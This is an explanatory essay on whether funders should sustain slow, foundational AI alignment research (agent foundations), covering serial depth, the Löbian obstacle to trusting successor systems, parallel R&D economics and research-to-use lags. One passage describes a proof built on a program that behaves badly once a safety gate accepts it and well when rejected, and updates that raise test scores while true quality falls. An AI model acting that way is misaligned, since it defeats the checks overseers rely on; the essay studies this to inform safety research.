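# Lead times and the option value of starting foundational alignment research early

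## The argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems reliably pursue goals that are good for people. Much of it consists of experiments on existing models. Agent foundations is a small branch that does mostly mathematical and conceptual research on what goal-directed reasoning systems are and when people can trust them. Some of its problems may take many years to solve. The work may be wasted if AI able to do most intellectual work arrives before the theorists finish. But if that AI arrives much later and nobody has kept funding the research, people may badly need results that don't exist.

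This leaves a funder with an awkward choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a foundation spends $1 million a year on five theorists who think they need ten years, but the forecasts its staff find most credible leave less time. The foundation could close the programme and move the money to research that engineers can apply to the next generation of models. It could also keep all five theorists, or keep two as a kind of insurance.

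Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away, so they had to explain why anyone should start the research that early. Twelve years later, such AI may be close, and theorists have to justify continuing the work.

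### What agent foundations studies

Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They doubted that testing alone could establish this, partly because of a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. A system smarter than its designers would have many more such options, and the designers could test only for the ones they thought of.

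Soares and Fallenstein wanted to explain formally what problem a system is supposed to solve and why that particular system solves it. The "why" has to wait until the system exists, but they thought work on the "what" could begin at once. They drew an analogy to chess, which Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 no mere machine could play, since no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, which is to lay out the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards from the ends. No computer can build the whole tree, but without the idea of it, it is hard to explain why any practical shortcut should work. Agent foundations research looks for the equivalent of that tree for goal-directed reasoning in general.

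MIRI gave the agenda this name in 2016 to distinguish it from a second one, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The field's several branches include decision theory and logical uncertainty. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should compare its options when, for instance, it may be dealing with a copy of itself. Logical uncertainty concerns facts that follow from what one already knows but take too long to work out. For example, someone with the full plans of a Rube Goldberg machine may still not know which chute the ball will drop into.

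Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast such an agent with someone playing a video game. The player is outside the game, can hold all of it in mind, and never has to think about changes to himself. A robot in the real world is smaller than its surroundings, is made of the same material, and can modify itself. Researchers disagree about whether alignment requires answering the questions these differences raise.

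### When can an agent trust its successor?

Suppose a program manages a city's water supply. Its goal is to keep the water safe, and it can replace itself with a cleverer version. Before it does so, it should check that the new version will still keep the water safe.

A program checking a cleverer new version of itself cannot work out what that version would do in every situation. If it could, it would already have all the new version's answers, and the new version would not be any cleverer. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who worked on the problem in 2013, called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. The old version must instead rely on general facts about how the new one makes decisions. People often do something similar. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a traveller plans a driving route through an unfamiliar city but leaves the individual steps to a future self.

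Formal logic is a natural place to look for such general facts, because engineers already use it where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. Suppose both versions take an action only after proving that it is safe. The old version might then reason that the new version will do only what it has proved safe, that whatever their shared axioms prove is true, and that whatever the new version does will therefore be safe.

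The trouble lies in the claim that whatever the axioms prove is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can already prove P itself. With □P standing for "P is provable", the theorem reads:

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a program that could prove its own axioms trustworthy for every statement could also prove that any action is safe, even poisoning a reservoir, so its proofs would be useless as a safety check. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. But a program that trusts its later versions without any grounds can put off a task forever, with each version leaving it to the next. This is called the procrastination paradox.

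One way around this may be to replace proof with probability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, although Soares and Fallenstein had warned that many related obstacles carried over into early probabilistic logics. Under Demski and colleagues' definition of trust, which does not rely on psychology, one decision-maker trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time.

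The paper then proves that one idealised agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This agent chooses, in a single calculation, a plan for what to do in every situation. The proof assumes that only outward behaviour affects how well things turn out. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it, so modifying itself can never leave the agent better off.

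The proof takes a few lines, and Demski and colleagues do not find it very satisfying. An agent that settles everything at once avoids the whole difficulty, which is trusting a later self whose choices it cannot foresee. Their next theorem covers an agent that chooses one action at a time. It comes closer to addressing the difficulty, but only by assuming that the agent's separate choices already fit together, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They write that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they yield significant practical advice. In a reply under *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), a post he wrote after MIRI closed its agent foundations team, Demski explained that copying a property is easy enough, and the hard part is trusting something that one cannot predict in detail.

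No experiment on today's models would settle the question, because it concerns systems whose choices the examiner cannot foresee. A theorist can prove a theorem, check whether its assumptions would hold for a real machine, find the one that presupposes the conclusion, and try again without it, but this can take a long time. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle in 2013. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes new logics meant to avoid it, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists it as a barrier to fully certifying a successor.

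Empirical alignment research gets feedback much faster than foundational research does. A team takes an existing model, retrains it or changes its instructions, and measures what happens. Applied to the successor problem, this approach uses a gate, such as a test suite or an automated reviewer, that accepts or rejects each proposed update. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no gate can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else if there is no limit on what the updated program may do. Their proof uses a program that checks the gate's verdict, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected. This is a worst case, and the proof does not establish how often real updates resemble it. If testers fix the length of the test and the number of candidates, a gate can be perfectly accurate about the test score. Even then, Moser and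 colleagues could construct a chain of updates in which the test score rises at every step while the true score falls. Theorists want to know when a good test score implies good behaviour outside the test, which more testing of the same kind cannot establish.

### The six premises

The argument for keeping slow research alive while advanced AI seems near needs six premises. Each of them could be false.

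1. The work has a long lead time. Lead time is the number of years between starting a line of research and having a result that someone can use. If the five theorists start in 2026 and engineers can apply their result in 2036, the lead time is ten years. Some of that may be serial depth, the minimum time a problem takes because its steps must follow one another: nobody can repair the weak assumption in a trust theorem until someone has proved the theorem. Parallelisable work, such as checking a hundred models for the same fault, goes faster with more people. The premise is false if a bigger team or a better idea would bring the result within a few years. The argument also collapses if the work never produces anything usable, however long it runs.

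2. The work needs trained people. A talent pipeline is the chain of recruitment, training and mentoring that turns newcomers into researchers who can lead work and train others. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, an independent researcher who began in 2022 compares the stage and scope of the work to starting a PhD. If a good mathematician from another field could read the papers and contribute within months, the premise would be false.

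3. Closing the programme is hard to undo. Irreversibility is the degree to which nobody can reverse the closure later at reasonable cost and in time. Cancelling a magazine subscription is easy to reverse, and felling an old forest is not. The restart cost is the money and delay needed to rebuild, say three years of recruiting and training before anyone does new research. When restarting is expensive, staying open has option value, which is what it is worth to keep a choice available until more is known. Someone who pays a deposit to hold a flat while waiting to hear about a job is buying an option, and so is a foundation that keeps two theorists until the forecasts firm up. This premise is false if the papers preserve most of what matters and a new group could pick them up quickly.

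4. Long timelines have real probability. Short timelines are scenarios in which AI able to do most intellectual work arrives within a few years, for example by 2029. In long timelines it arrives only after a decade or more, for example in 2045. Forecasters often have different milestones in mind (passing a set of exams, or replacing people in nearly every office job), so a date means little without its milestone. Leverage is how much a given effort changes the outcome if a particular scenario is the true one. A result due in 2036 has little or no leverage if AI arrives in 2029, and may have a great deal if it arrives in 2045. The premise is false if advanced AI is almost certain to come soon.

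5. Keeping the programme costs little. The relevant cost is the opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same money and people. For the foundation that may be much more than $1 million a year. If two of the theorists would otherwise have found a serious flaw in a model about to reach the public, the missed discovery counts too. A programme can have a small budget and still fail this premise, if its researchers are scarce and would do far more good elsewhere.

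6. AI systems will not make early human work redundant. A hand-off means passing unfinished research to AI systems that continue it, as when theorists give a half-built proof to a model in 2031. The premise allows for hand-offs, because early work may be what makes a good one possible. Soares and Fallenstein give an example. One could ask a capable system for better approximations to ideal Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. Asking it for "good ways to revise how confident you are" would be much riskier if nobody yet understood probability theory. The premise is false if AI systems could start from nothing, reach the same results in time, and leave people able to tell that the results were right.

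The premises about lead time and timelines are in tension. Suppose the foundation closes its programme now, before any real progress, changes its mind in 2031, and takes three years to rebuild. The ten years of research then end in 2044 instead of 2036. If AI arrives before 2036, the closure loses only partial results, since the research would have been unfinished on either schedule. If AI arrives after 2044, the research would have been finished on both. The closure therefore does its damage if AI arrives between those dates. A longer lead time moves this window later, where fewer of the foundation's forecasts reach, but doesn't widen it. A longer pause or slower rebuilding does widen it, and the window has no end if nobody ever restarts the work.

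### The case for working on what pays off soon

The main alternative is to put the money and people into research that engineers can use within a few years. Someone can hold this view without thinking theory is worthless or long timelines are impossible. Whoever builds the first very capable systems will use the safety methods that exist at the time. On short timelines, those methods might include a better way to detect deception in a trained model, but probably not a half-proved theorem. On long timelines, researchers will have time to return to the theory, quite possibly with more money and help from AI systems. Soares and Fallenstein themselves allowed that early smarter-than-human systems could take over some of the design work, if people could trust the systems' research enough.

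On this view, the foundation should accept that it may lose something by letting the five theorists go. It would be betting that what they could do for the models of the next three years is worth more than a theorem in 2036, even allowing for the chance that nobody reassembles the group.

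## Why adding people may not speed up theoretical work

The foundation's five theorists think they need ten years. If some of that work takes a fixed time however many people join in, the foundation can't close the programme now and make up the lost years later by hiring a large team. Closing it would risk little if ten theorists could do the same work in five years and fifty could do it in one, because the foundation could wait until the forecasts were more certain and hire the team then if it still wanted the result.

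### A minimum time

A simple formula separates these two possibilities. Let s be the serial depth of the problem in years. Let P be the rest of the work in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is what one person gets done in a year, and let N be the number of researchers. The time to finish is then

T(N) = s + P/N

Under this formula the parallelisable work divides perfectly, so twice as many people finish it in half the time.

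Suppose, purely for illustration, that s is 8 years and P is 120 researcher-years. Ten people would need 8 + 12 = 20 years, and forty would need 8 + 3 = 11. A thousand people would still need slightly more than 8 years, and no number of people could finish in less than 8.

Extra people help a great deal at first. Going from ten researchers to twenty saves six years, while going from forty to eighty saves only eighteen months. Agent foundations is a small field, so each good recruit may well still shorten the work noticeably, even if s is large. The minimum matters most to a funder who plans to wait and then hire many people at once.

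Suppose that advanced AI will arrive in ten years and that the result must be ready by then. If the work starts today, sixty people are enough, because the serial part takes eight years and they can do the parallel part in two. If it starts a year late, it takes 120 people. If it starts three years late, no number of people can finish in time, because only seven years remain and the serial part alone takes eight. The table compares this with a problem that has the same P but a serial depth of only two years.

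| Delay before starting | Researchers needed if s = 8 | Researchers needed if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 15 |
| 1 year | 120 | 18 |
| 2 years | No number is enough | 20 |
| 3 years | No number is enough | 24 |
| 5 years | No number is enough | 40 |

With s = 2, a foundation that waits three years can catch up by paying for 24 researchers instead of 15. With s = 8, it can't catch up however many researchers it funds. Much of the argument for sustaining slow research therefore depends on which value of s is closer to the truth for alignment theory.

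### Is safety work more serial than building AI?

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wondered whether slower economic growth might improve humanity's chances with AI. He thought safety research was more mathematical and depended more on insights that build on one another. People building AI without worrying about safety could more easily combine different teams' work and would gain more from raw computing power. He expected a richer world to speed up both kinds of work but to help the builders more. He would have preferred unsafe AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035.

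Yudkowsky thought the most likely cause of failure was the total amount of research that must be done in sequence to develop a strong enough theory of stable self-improvement, including the problem of trusting a successor. He didn't estimate this serial depth, but in the discussion that followed, he wrote that even 80 years would not make him relax about it.

One critic objected that the argument required many claims to all be true, including that powerful AI would come fairly soon, that its safety would depend on a theory of stable goals, and that serial depth was the main obstacle to that theory. The critic gave each claim at most even odds and all of them together less than a 1% chance. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing one route to it into enough steps and ignoring other routes, for example by listing everything that supposedly had to go right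 for a moon landing. His reply is a fair criticism of the critic's arithmetic, but it adds no evidence that the theory requires deeply serial work.

Another reader pointed out that chip research already had all the money it could use, while safety research had very little. A crowded field is already close to its minimum completion time, so adding people saves less. For example, an AI development project with 4 years of serial work (s = 4), 6,000 person-years of parallel work (P = 6,000) and 3,000 people would take six years, and doubling its staff would cut that to five. Doubling a ten-person safety team with s = 8 and P = 120 would cut its time from 20 years to 14. A small field can therefore gain more from growth than a large one, even if its work is more serial, though in this example the safety team would still finish many years after the AI project.

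Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that economic growth has the opposite effect and helps projects that parallelise badly. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a working life. One person can then do in sequence what several people would otherwise have done in parallel. A robotic car, for example, gives a researcher back the hours she used to spend driving, so in effect she works for longer before someone else replaces her and has to start from ignorance.

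Grace argues that s, measured in calendar years, can shrink. How far depends on why the work takes years. Fewer chores and better tools will help if theorists are short of hours to think, but they probably won't help much if progress depends on a new generation growing up and seeing the problem differently.

An interview with Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, has also been cited against Yudkowsky's claim (Wiblin and Harris 2019, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*). Christiano thought that speeding up all AI work, on both safety and capabilities, would make little difference to alignment, because it would mostly make everything happen sooner, with side effects that are hard to judge. He didn't mention serial or parallel work when making this point, so it is a stretch to read it as a direct rebuttal.

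Christiano's conclusion holds only if the serial part of the work speeds up along with everything else, and here it conflicts with Yudkowsky's view. If everything goes 20 per cent faster, the sixty people who could just meet a ten-year deadline now face a deadline in 8.3 years, but they also finish in 8.3 years and still meet it. If the faster pace helps only the parallelisable part of their work, the deadline still moves to 8.3 years, but they need 8 years for the serial part and 1.7 for the rest, so they miss it by more than a year.

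He was also willing to give up some time in exchange for people. He thought it sounded like a good trade to have twice as many people working on machine learning if half of them cared about the long-term future, and the main drawback he named was less time to think about alignment. He also saw some benefit in faster AI progress early on, because it might prevent a sudden burst later, when investors realised how much labour they could automate. A foundation could reasonably accept that trade if it thought s was small, but if s takes up most of the time before the deadline, the extra people arrive too late to help.

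### Soares's toy model

Nate Soares, who wrote the 2014 agenda with Fallenstein and was running MIRI by 2022, turned the idea of serial depth into a toy model that year. He was answering researchers who said that their work sped up AI but sped up alignment more, and was therefore good on balance. He assumed the following:

- Aligning a generally capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research.
- Of these, 900 can be done in separate five-year chunks, for instance by 180 people over five years. A more realistic version has 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.
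- The other 100 person-years consist of four chunks that take 25 serial years each. Nobody can finish any of the four in less than 25 years.

The four long chunks take 25 years each but can run in parallel, so the research needs at least 25 years. If the AI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. Suppose a discovery would complete all 900 person-years of parallelisable research but also bring the AI two years closer. It would complete nine-tenths of the work, measured in person-years, but leave only 24 years for the chunks that need 25, so alignment would fail.

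The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that each long chunk takes 25 years. If each took 15, losing two years would do no harm and the discovery would be well worth the delay. Soares did not derive the 25 years from data. He said that 25 years felt fairly fast to him for research of this kind, and he called the whole scenario a simplification of what he believed.

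He supported this with an account of why some research takes so long. He placed research on a spectrum from parallelisable to serial. Studying an AI's mind by observation was at the parallelisable end, because with good enough tools many people could examine different parts of it at the same time. Work that depends on having the right concepts was at the serial end. He placed most alignment research somewhere between, and his rule of thumb was that it parallelises better the closer it stays to observing how existing systems behave.

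Soares thought new concepts can take a generation because fields often grow up around ideas that are slightly wrong, and the people who developed those ideas find it hard to see past them. Their students learn the technical methods well enough to understand where they fail, and are young enough to try a different approach. He saw this pattern in the history of analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. If alignment needs three such rounds, a five-year rush at the end would be too short for them, however many people joined it. Soares also thought some advances need one person to spend several years alone rebuilding a subject's ideas, and gave Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's work on algebraic geometry as examples.

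If he is right about generations, the foundation has to do more than employ two theorists as insurance. New ideas would come from people who learned the current, half-right ones while young. Two theorists without students would preserve what they know but wouldn't train the people who might replace it.

One reader objected that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, which may be unusually serial. Engineering often speeds up dramatically when a country assigns many more people to it, as in wartime. Another person replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle how to do it, but that many engineers could help once someone finds a workable framework to build on. This reply limits the argument about serial work to the early stage of a subject, which a single breakthrough could end sooner than anyone expected.

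Another reader doubted that funders could tell which research is serial. A rule to protect serial work first is useful only if they know this, and they may find out only by running many parallelisable experiments.

Soares has also described trying to finish the work in fewer years by adding people. He tried several times to get researchers who could each lead a project to lead in the same direction, and failed each time. He thinks this is because most people can't make progress on alignment without an intuition to follow, and each new person's intuition leads in a different direction. He allowed that someone else might succeed. This is more direct evidence than the toy model because it concerns real alignment researchers, but it is still one manager's account of his own experience.

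### Trying several approaches at once

If a foundation hires ten theorists and each takes a different approach, they can't divide the work of one long approach among them, but one of them may find a shorter approach, or the only one that works. Economists worked out in the 1960s when this kind of duplication saves time.

Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, imagined a project with many possible approaches, each with the same small chance p of solving the problem. If researchers try N of them, the chance that at least one works is

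1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten independent approaches each have a 0.20 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 0.89. Ten teams can try them all in one period. One team trying them in turn may need ten periods, but it can stop as soon as one works. On average it would take about four and a half periods and pay for as many attempts, while the ten teams would take one period and pay for ten. Scherer showed that each further reduction in time achieved this way generally costs more than the last.

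Scherer also showed that the larger the yearly benefits of a solution, the more approaches a funder should pay to run at the same time. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) adds that the number should also rise as each approach becomes less likely to succeed. The atomic bomb project was an extreme case. American officials at first backed five methods of producing the material for the bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. The officials' ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so if they had backed only one, they could easily have chosen the wrong one.

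This is a reasonable argument for hiring more theorists even if Soares is right that they won't work in the same direction. Anyone who thinks alignment theory has a small chance of a very large benefit should want people to try more approaches and to start sooner.

An example that Scherer takes from the economist Richard Nelson shows how much time testing designs in parallel can save, and where the saving stops. An air force wants a new fighter. Building a prototype to test a design takes 20 months and costs $10 million. With probability 0.4 the design is good and needs another 20 months and $50 million. Otherwise it needs another 50 months and $100 million. With one prototype, the project takes an expected 58 months and costs an expected $90 million. With two prototypes built at the same time, the expected time falls to 50.8 months and the expected cost to $88 million, because the air force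 is more likely to find a good design.

By the same arithmetic, five prototypes bring the expected time down to about 42 months. No number of prototypes can bring it below 40, because even the best design needs 20 months of testing followed by 20 months of development. Trying several approaches at once therefore protects the air force against a slow design, but it doesn't shorten the steps that the fastest design must go through in sequence.

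Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. Scherer calculated that a sequence of up to three would take longer, 65.7 months on average, but would cost only $80.4 million. Working in sequence also lets researchers use what they learn from one failure to plan the next attempt, which they can't do if all the approaches start together. This matters for agent foundations because each new proof tends to start from the flaw in the last one, so ten theorists who start on the same day from the same papers may all spend their first two years discovering the same flaw.

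Combining simultaneous and successive attempts does well in Scherer's calculations. In one of them, each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, and the most profitable plan for a single year was to run 108 attempts at once. Planning up to 174 attempts over two years, and skipping the second batch if the first produced a success, was substantially more profitable, though the average time to finish rose from one year to 1.42 years. Spreading the attempts over three or four years added little more profit. For the foundation, the equivalent would be to support several theorists with different ideas now and decide whom to hire next after seeing which ideas failed.

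The calculations also assume that the approaches succeed or fail independently. Scherer warned that when one organisation runs several approaches, they tend to follow the line its leaders favour. A small research community that learned the subject from the same few people could easily have the same problem.

These models differ most from alignment theory in that Scherer's project managers can list their approaches in advance and tell whether one has worked. Thomas Edison is supposed to have tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp, and he could see whether each one glowed. A theorist may spend five years on an idea before learning that it doesn't work, and may not be able to name a second idea worth trying. Hiring more people may still be worthwhile, but nobody can calculate how much time it will save.

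### When AI multiplies the number of researchers

So far N has meant the number of people. If AI systems can do research, N could rise a thousandfold within a year or two. Economists often model research effort by raising the number of workers to a power below one. With a power of 0.4, fifty times as many workers get the work done only about five times as fast. These models allow for diminishing returns but have no equivalent of s, so in them progress can be made as fast as one likes by adding enough researchers.

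Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that there is a limit to how much adding people can speed up progress. Trammell imagines a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join the staff, the factory won't double its productivity in the next ten minutes. Someone has to think of an improvement, install it and test it, and the factory will probably need several rounds of this.

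In his model, useful research effort is limited by the supply of researchers and equipment or by what he calls parallelisation technology, whichever is scarcer. Parallelisation technology means the tools and methods for dividing up research, running the parts in parallel and combining the results. An accurate simulation of the factory would be an example, because engineers could use it to test many changes at the same time. Once there are more researchers than can be coordinated with the current tools, adding more has no effect until the tools improve.

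Trammell applies this to a feedback loop that many forecasters worry about, in which AI systems improve AI, which in turn provides more and better AI researchers. The result depends on how fast parallelisation technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the limit doesn't bind. Progress then accelerates explosively whenever the older models predict that it will.
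- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technology being developed, progress still explodes, only later.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth does not go on accelerating.

He doesn't claim to know which case is true, and writes that the quantity that decides it "has barely been studied". He suggests an experiment in which researchers give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and watch for when additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. The experiment would have to separate this duplication from the fact that good ideas ordinarily get harder to find as a project advances.

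Under the model, a million AI researchers might speed up slow theoretical work much less than their number implies. Unlike people, new copies can start with everything earlier copies know, so they don't need years of training, and Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies of one AI model also tend to think alike, which is a severe form of Scherer's problem of correlated approaches. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

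Adding copies of an AI system only raises N. A system that thinks faster than a person, or is better at choosing what to try next, could reduce s itself, and Trammell treats such improvements as a separate way for automation to speed up research. His model doesn't cover whether AI systems could do original alignment theory at all.

The model also weakens the AI development half of Yudkowsky's comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares need alignment theory to be more serial than AI development, because the deadline depends on how fast the developers go. But AI development is partly serial too. Some calculations in any training run must wait for earlier ones, and more chips let a company do more runs at once without making each run shorter. If such limits slow developers down, theorists have more time before the deadline. Trammell doesn't estimate s for alignment research, so his work can't show which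 side has the larger s.

### How large is s for alignment theory?

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 article by the philosopher Toby Ord, lists serial depth among several reasons for starting some work early. Ord compared it to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to wait for the one below. But he was least certain of this factor, because he didn't know how many years ahead such research would need to start. In the examples he knew from the business literature, the lead time was a couple of years at most. If alignment theory were similar, the foundation would be in the right-hand column of the table, and a three-year pause would cost it the money to hire some extra staff.

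The thirteen years that theorists have spent on the Löbian obstacle don't show that s is larger than that, because few people have worked on it, and a small team takes a long time over any large problem, serial or not. Suppose ten researchers need 20 years to solve a problem. That fits s = 8 and P = 120, but it fits s = 0 and P = 200 equally well. Forty researchers would have needed 11 years in the first case and five in the second. Nobody can tell the two cases apart by watching one small group. Soares's failed attempts to get researchers to work in one direction are some evidence for the first, though they could also have failed because he picked the wrong people or managed them badly.

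Some steps in the theory have to follow others, but they need not take years. For example, Demski and colleagues found their first theorem about trust unsatisfying and went on to a harder one in the same paper.

The claim that the steps take decades rests mainly on Soares's reading of how mathematics and physics developed. He may be right about that history, and people can check by looking at how long particular ideas took to develop and what delayed them.

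## How long theoretical ideas have taken to become useful

Economists and historians have measured delays between research and its use that range from about three years to more than a century. Much of the spread arises because some counted from when a paper came out, and others from when somebody posed a question or when an invention first became possible. The foundation's five theorists have a question but no finished answer, so they face both the time to a proof and the time from the proof to its use.

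### From a published result to its use

Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, measured accumulated academic science and tested how well it explained productivity in manufacturing industries. He found that research affected an industry's productivity roughly 20 years after it appeared. The lag was roughly 10 years for academic technology and roughly 30 for science that reached an industry through other industries.

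An industry's productivity rises noticeably only after many firms have adopted an idea, so someone may have used it years earlier. A few companies build the most capable AI models, and adoption by one of them could matter a great deal, so 20 years may be too long an estimate for alignment. But Adams counts from publication, which leaves out the years researchers spent getting the result.

Adams also concluded that basic research becomes less valuable relative to development when real interest rates rise. At 2 per cent interest, a benefit 20 years away is worth 67 per cent of the same benefit today, and at 5 per cent it is worth 38 per cent. The value of a benefit three years away falls only from 94 to 86 per cent. A growing chance that advanced AI will arrive before slow alignment research produces results similarly reduces the value of that research relative to faster work.

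Other researchers notice new results much sooner than industries profit from them. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) measured the most common gap between a scientific paper and the papers that cite it. This gap averaged three years, both between universities and between firms and universities. In related measurements for American universities, citations peaked after 2.85 years in chemistry and after 4.25 years in computer science, the slowest field. So if the theorists publish in 2036, others may well be discussing the result by 2040, but a citation doesn't mean that anyone has used the result in practice.

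In *The Dual Frontier*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) measured the distance between research and patents in citation steps rather than years. They linked 4.8 million US patents and 32 million journal articles through their citations, then looked for the shortest chain from each patent to an article and from each article to a patent. About 80 per cent of the articles cited at least once led to a patent, usually in two to four steps.

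A chain of only two steps can span 124 years. Bernhard Riemann described the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, Einstein used it for general relativity in 1915, and the first GPS satellite, whose clocks need relativistic corrections, was launched in 1978. The 80 per cent figure is mildly encouraging for theorists whose work has no obvious application, though a patent can cite an article without depending on it.

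Theoretical computer science is a closer comparison than manufacturing. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues published differential privacy, a mathematical definition of how much a published statistic may reveal about any one person. The US Census Bureau used it in a public map of commuting patterns two years later. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Thirty-one years later, in 2016, the cryptocurrency Zcash built them into its payments. The Census Bureau already had a legal duty to protect people's answers and could use differential privacy almost at once, but zero-knowledge proofs weren't practical until they took far less computation.

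*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026) describes how people confuse the pace of research with the pace of adoption. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, thinks new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and some take much longer. He estimates that neural networks took sixty years, during which people declared them dead many times. These figures are an experienced researcher's judgement, not a measurement, but they cover the stage the theorists are in, which Adams's lags leave out.

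### From a question to a proof

Mathematicians often leave a record of when a question was posed and when it was answered. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, collected these dates, where they existed, for conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. The work was for AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting. Many of the conjectures were still open, and leaving them out would have made resolution times look too short. The analysis therefore used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends. It counts a conjecture posed in 1950 and still open in 2020 as having taken at least 70 years.

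An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the data closely. On that curve, the share of conjectures still open after t years is

S(t) = 2^(−t/117)

About 6 per cent of conjectures would be resolved within ten years and 11 per cent within twenty. Under this curve, a conjecture that has been open for a century has the same 6 per cent chance of being resolved in the next decade as a new one.

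The foundation may not need one particular theorem. If any of ten independent results would be useful, the chance that researchers prove at least one of them within ten years is 1 − 2^(−100/117), or about 45 per cent, by Scherer's formula for independent attempts.

Bergal warns that remembered conjectures are a biased sample. People may remember a conjecture because it was unusually hard, which would make the estimated half-life too long. Or they may be more likely to remember old conjectures that somebody solved, which would make it too short. The estimate may also be out of date, since AI models have solved over half the problems in a recent test of research mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

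The 117-year figure is hard to apply to agent foundations because the sample consists of conjectures, which are precise statements that are either true or false. Theorists working on trust between an agent and its successor are still deciding what statement they want to prove. They may spend most of their time finding the right definition and then prove the result quickly.

### From possible to built

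Brian Potter's *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*, published in Construction Physics, used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, to estimate how much earlier each of 190 major inventions could have appeared. An invention counted as possible if a hypothetical team of highly skilled engineers and craftsmen, in a well-equipped workshop of the period, could have built a working example within five years.

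Claude gave a date range for 166 of the 190 inventions, from the earliest plausible date to a later one by which several independent teams would probably have succeeded. Potter had Claude check its factual claims about 20 of the inventions against sources, which supported about 97 per cent of the claims. It was harder to test whether Claude had identified what really delayed each invention, so Potter read its reasoning on inventions he knew well.

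*Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a Marginal Revolution commentary by the economist Alex Tabarrok, calls it reassuring that inventors tend to make useful technologies quite soon after they become possible. The aeroplane, for example, was not possible until there was an engine powerful enough for its weight.

Potter allowed his imaginary team to experiment, and even to invent one simple missing component, but not to discover a new scientific framework. A team trying to build a transistor in the early twentieth century couldn't use quantum theory that physicists hadn't worked out yet. The short waits therefore begin after the necessary theory exists. If alignment works the same way, engineers might build on a theory of trustworthy successors fairly soon after someone produces it. The foundation needs to know how long the theory itself would take, and Potter's method doesn't measure that.

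He also counted an invention as soon as one example worked, however impractical it was. John Loud invented a ballpoint pen in 1888, but practical ones didn't appear until the 1930s. A theorem about an idealised agent is likewise closer to a first working example than to a practical tool.

### Logical induction

Alignment theory has a short history, but a few of its lines of work have clear starting dates. Soares and Fallenstein put logical uncertainty on their list of open problems in 2014, though logicians had been trying to assign probabilities to mathematical statements since the 1960s. In September 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors at MIRI published *Logical Induction*.

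"Logical Induction" describes a hypothetical market where traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a mathematical statement is true, for instance that the millionth digit of π is 7. The price of a share serves as a probability, so this one should be about 10 cents before anyone computes the digit. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover proves one statement after another. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

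Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can set such prices. They also proved that the prices converge to consistent probabilities and reflect patterns long before the theorem prover confirms them, and that the program comes to treat its own later prices as reliable. This last property addresses a small part of the successor problem, for beliefs instead of actions.

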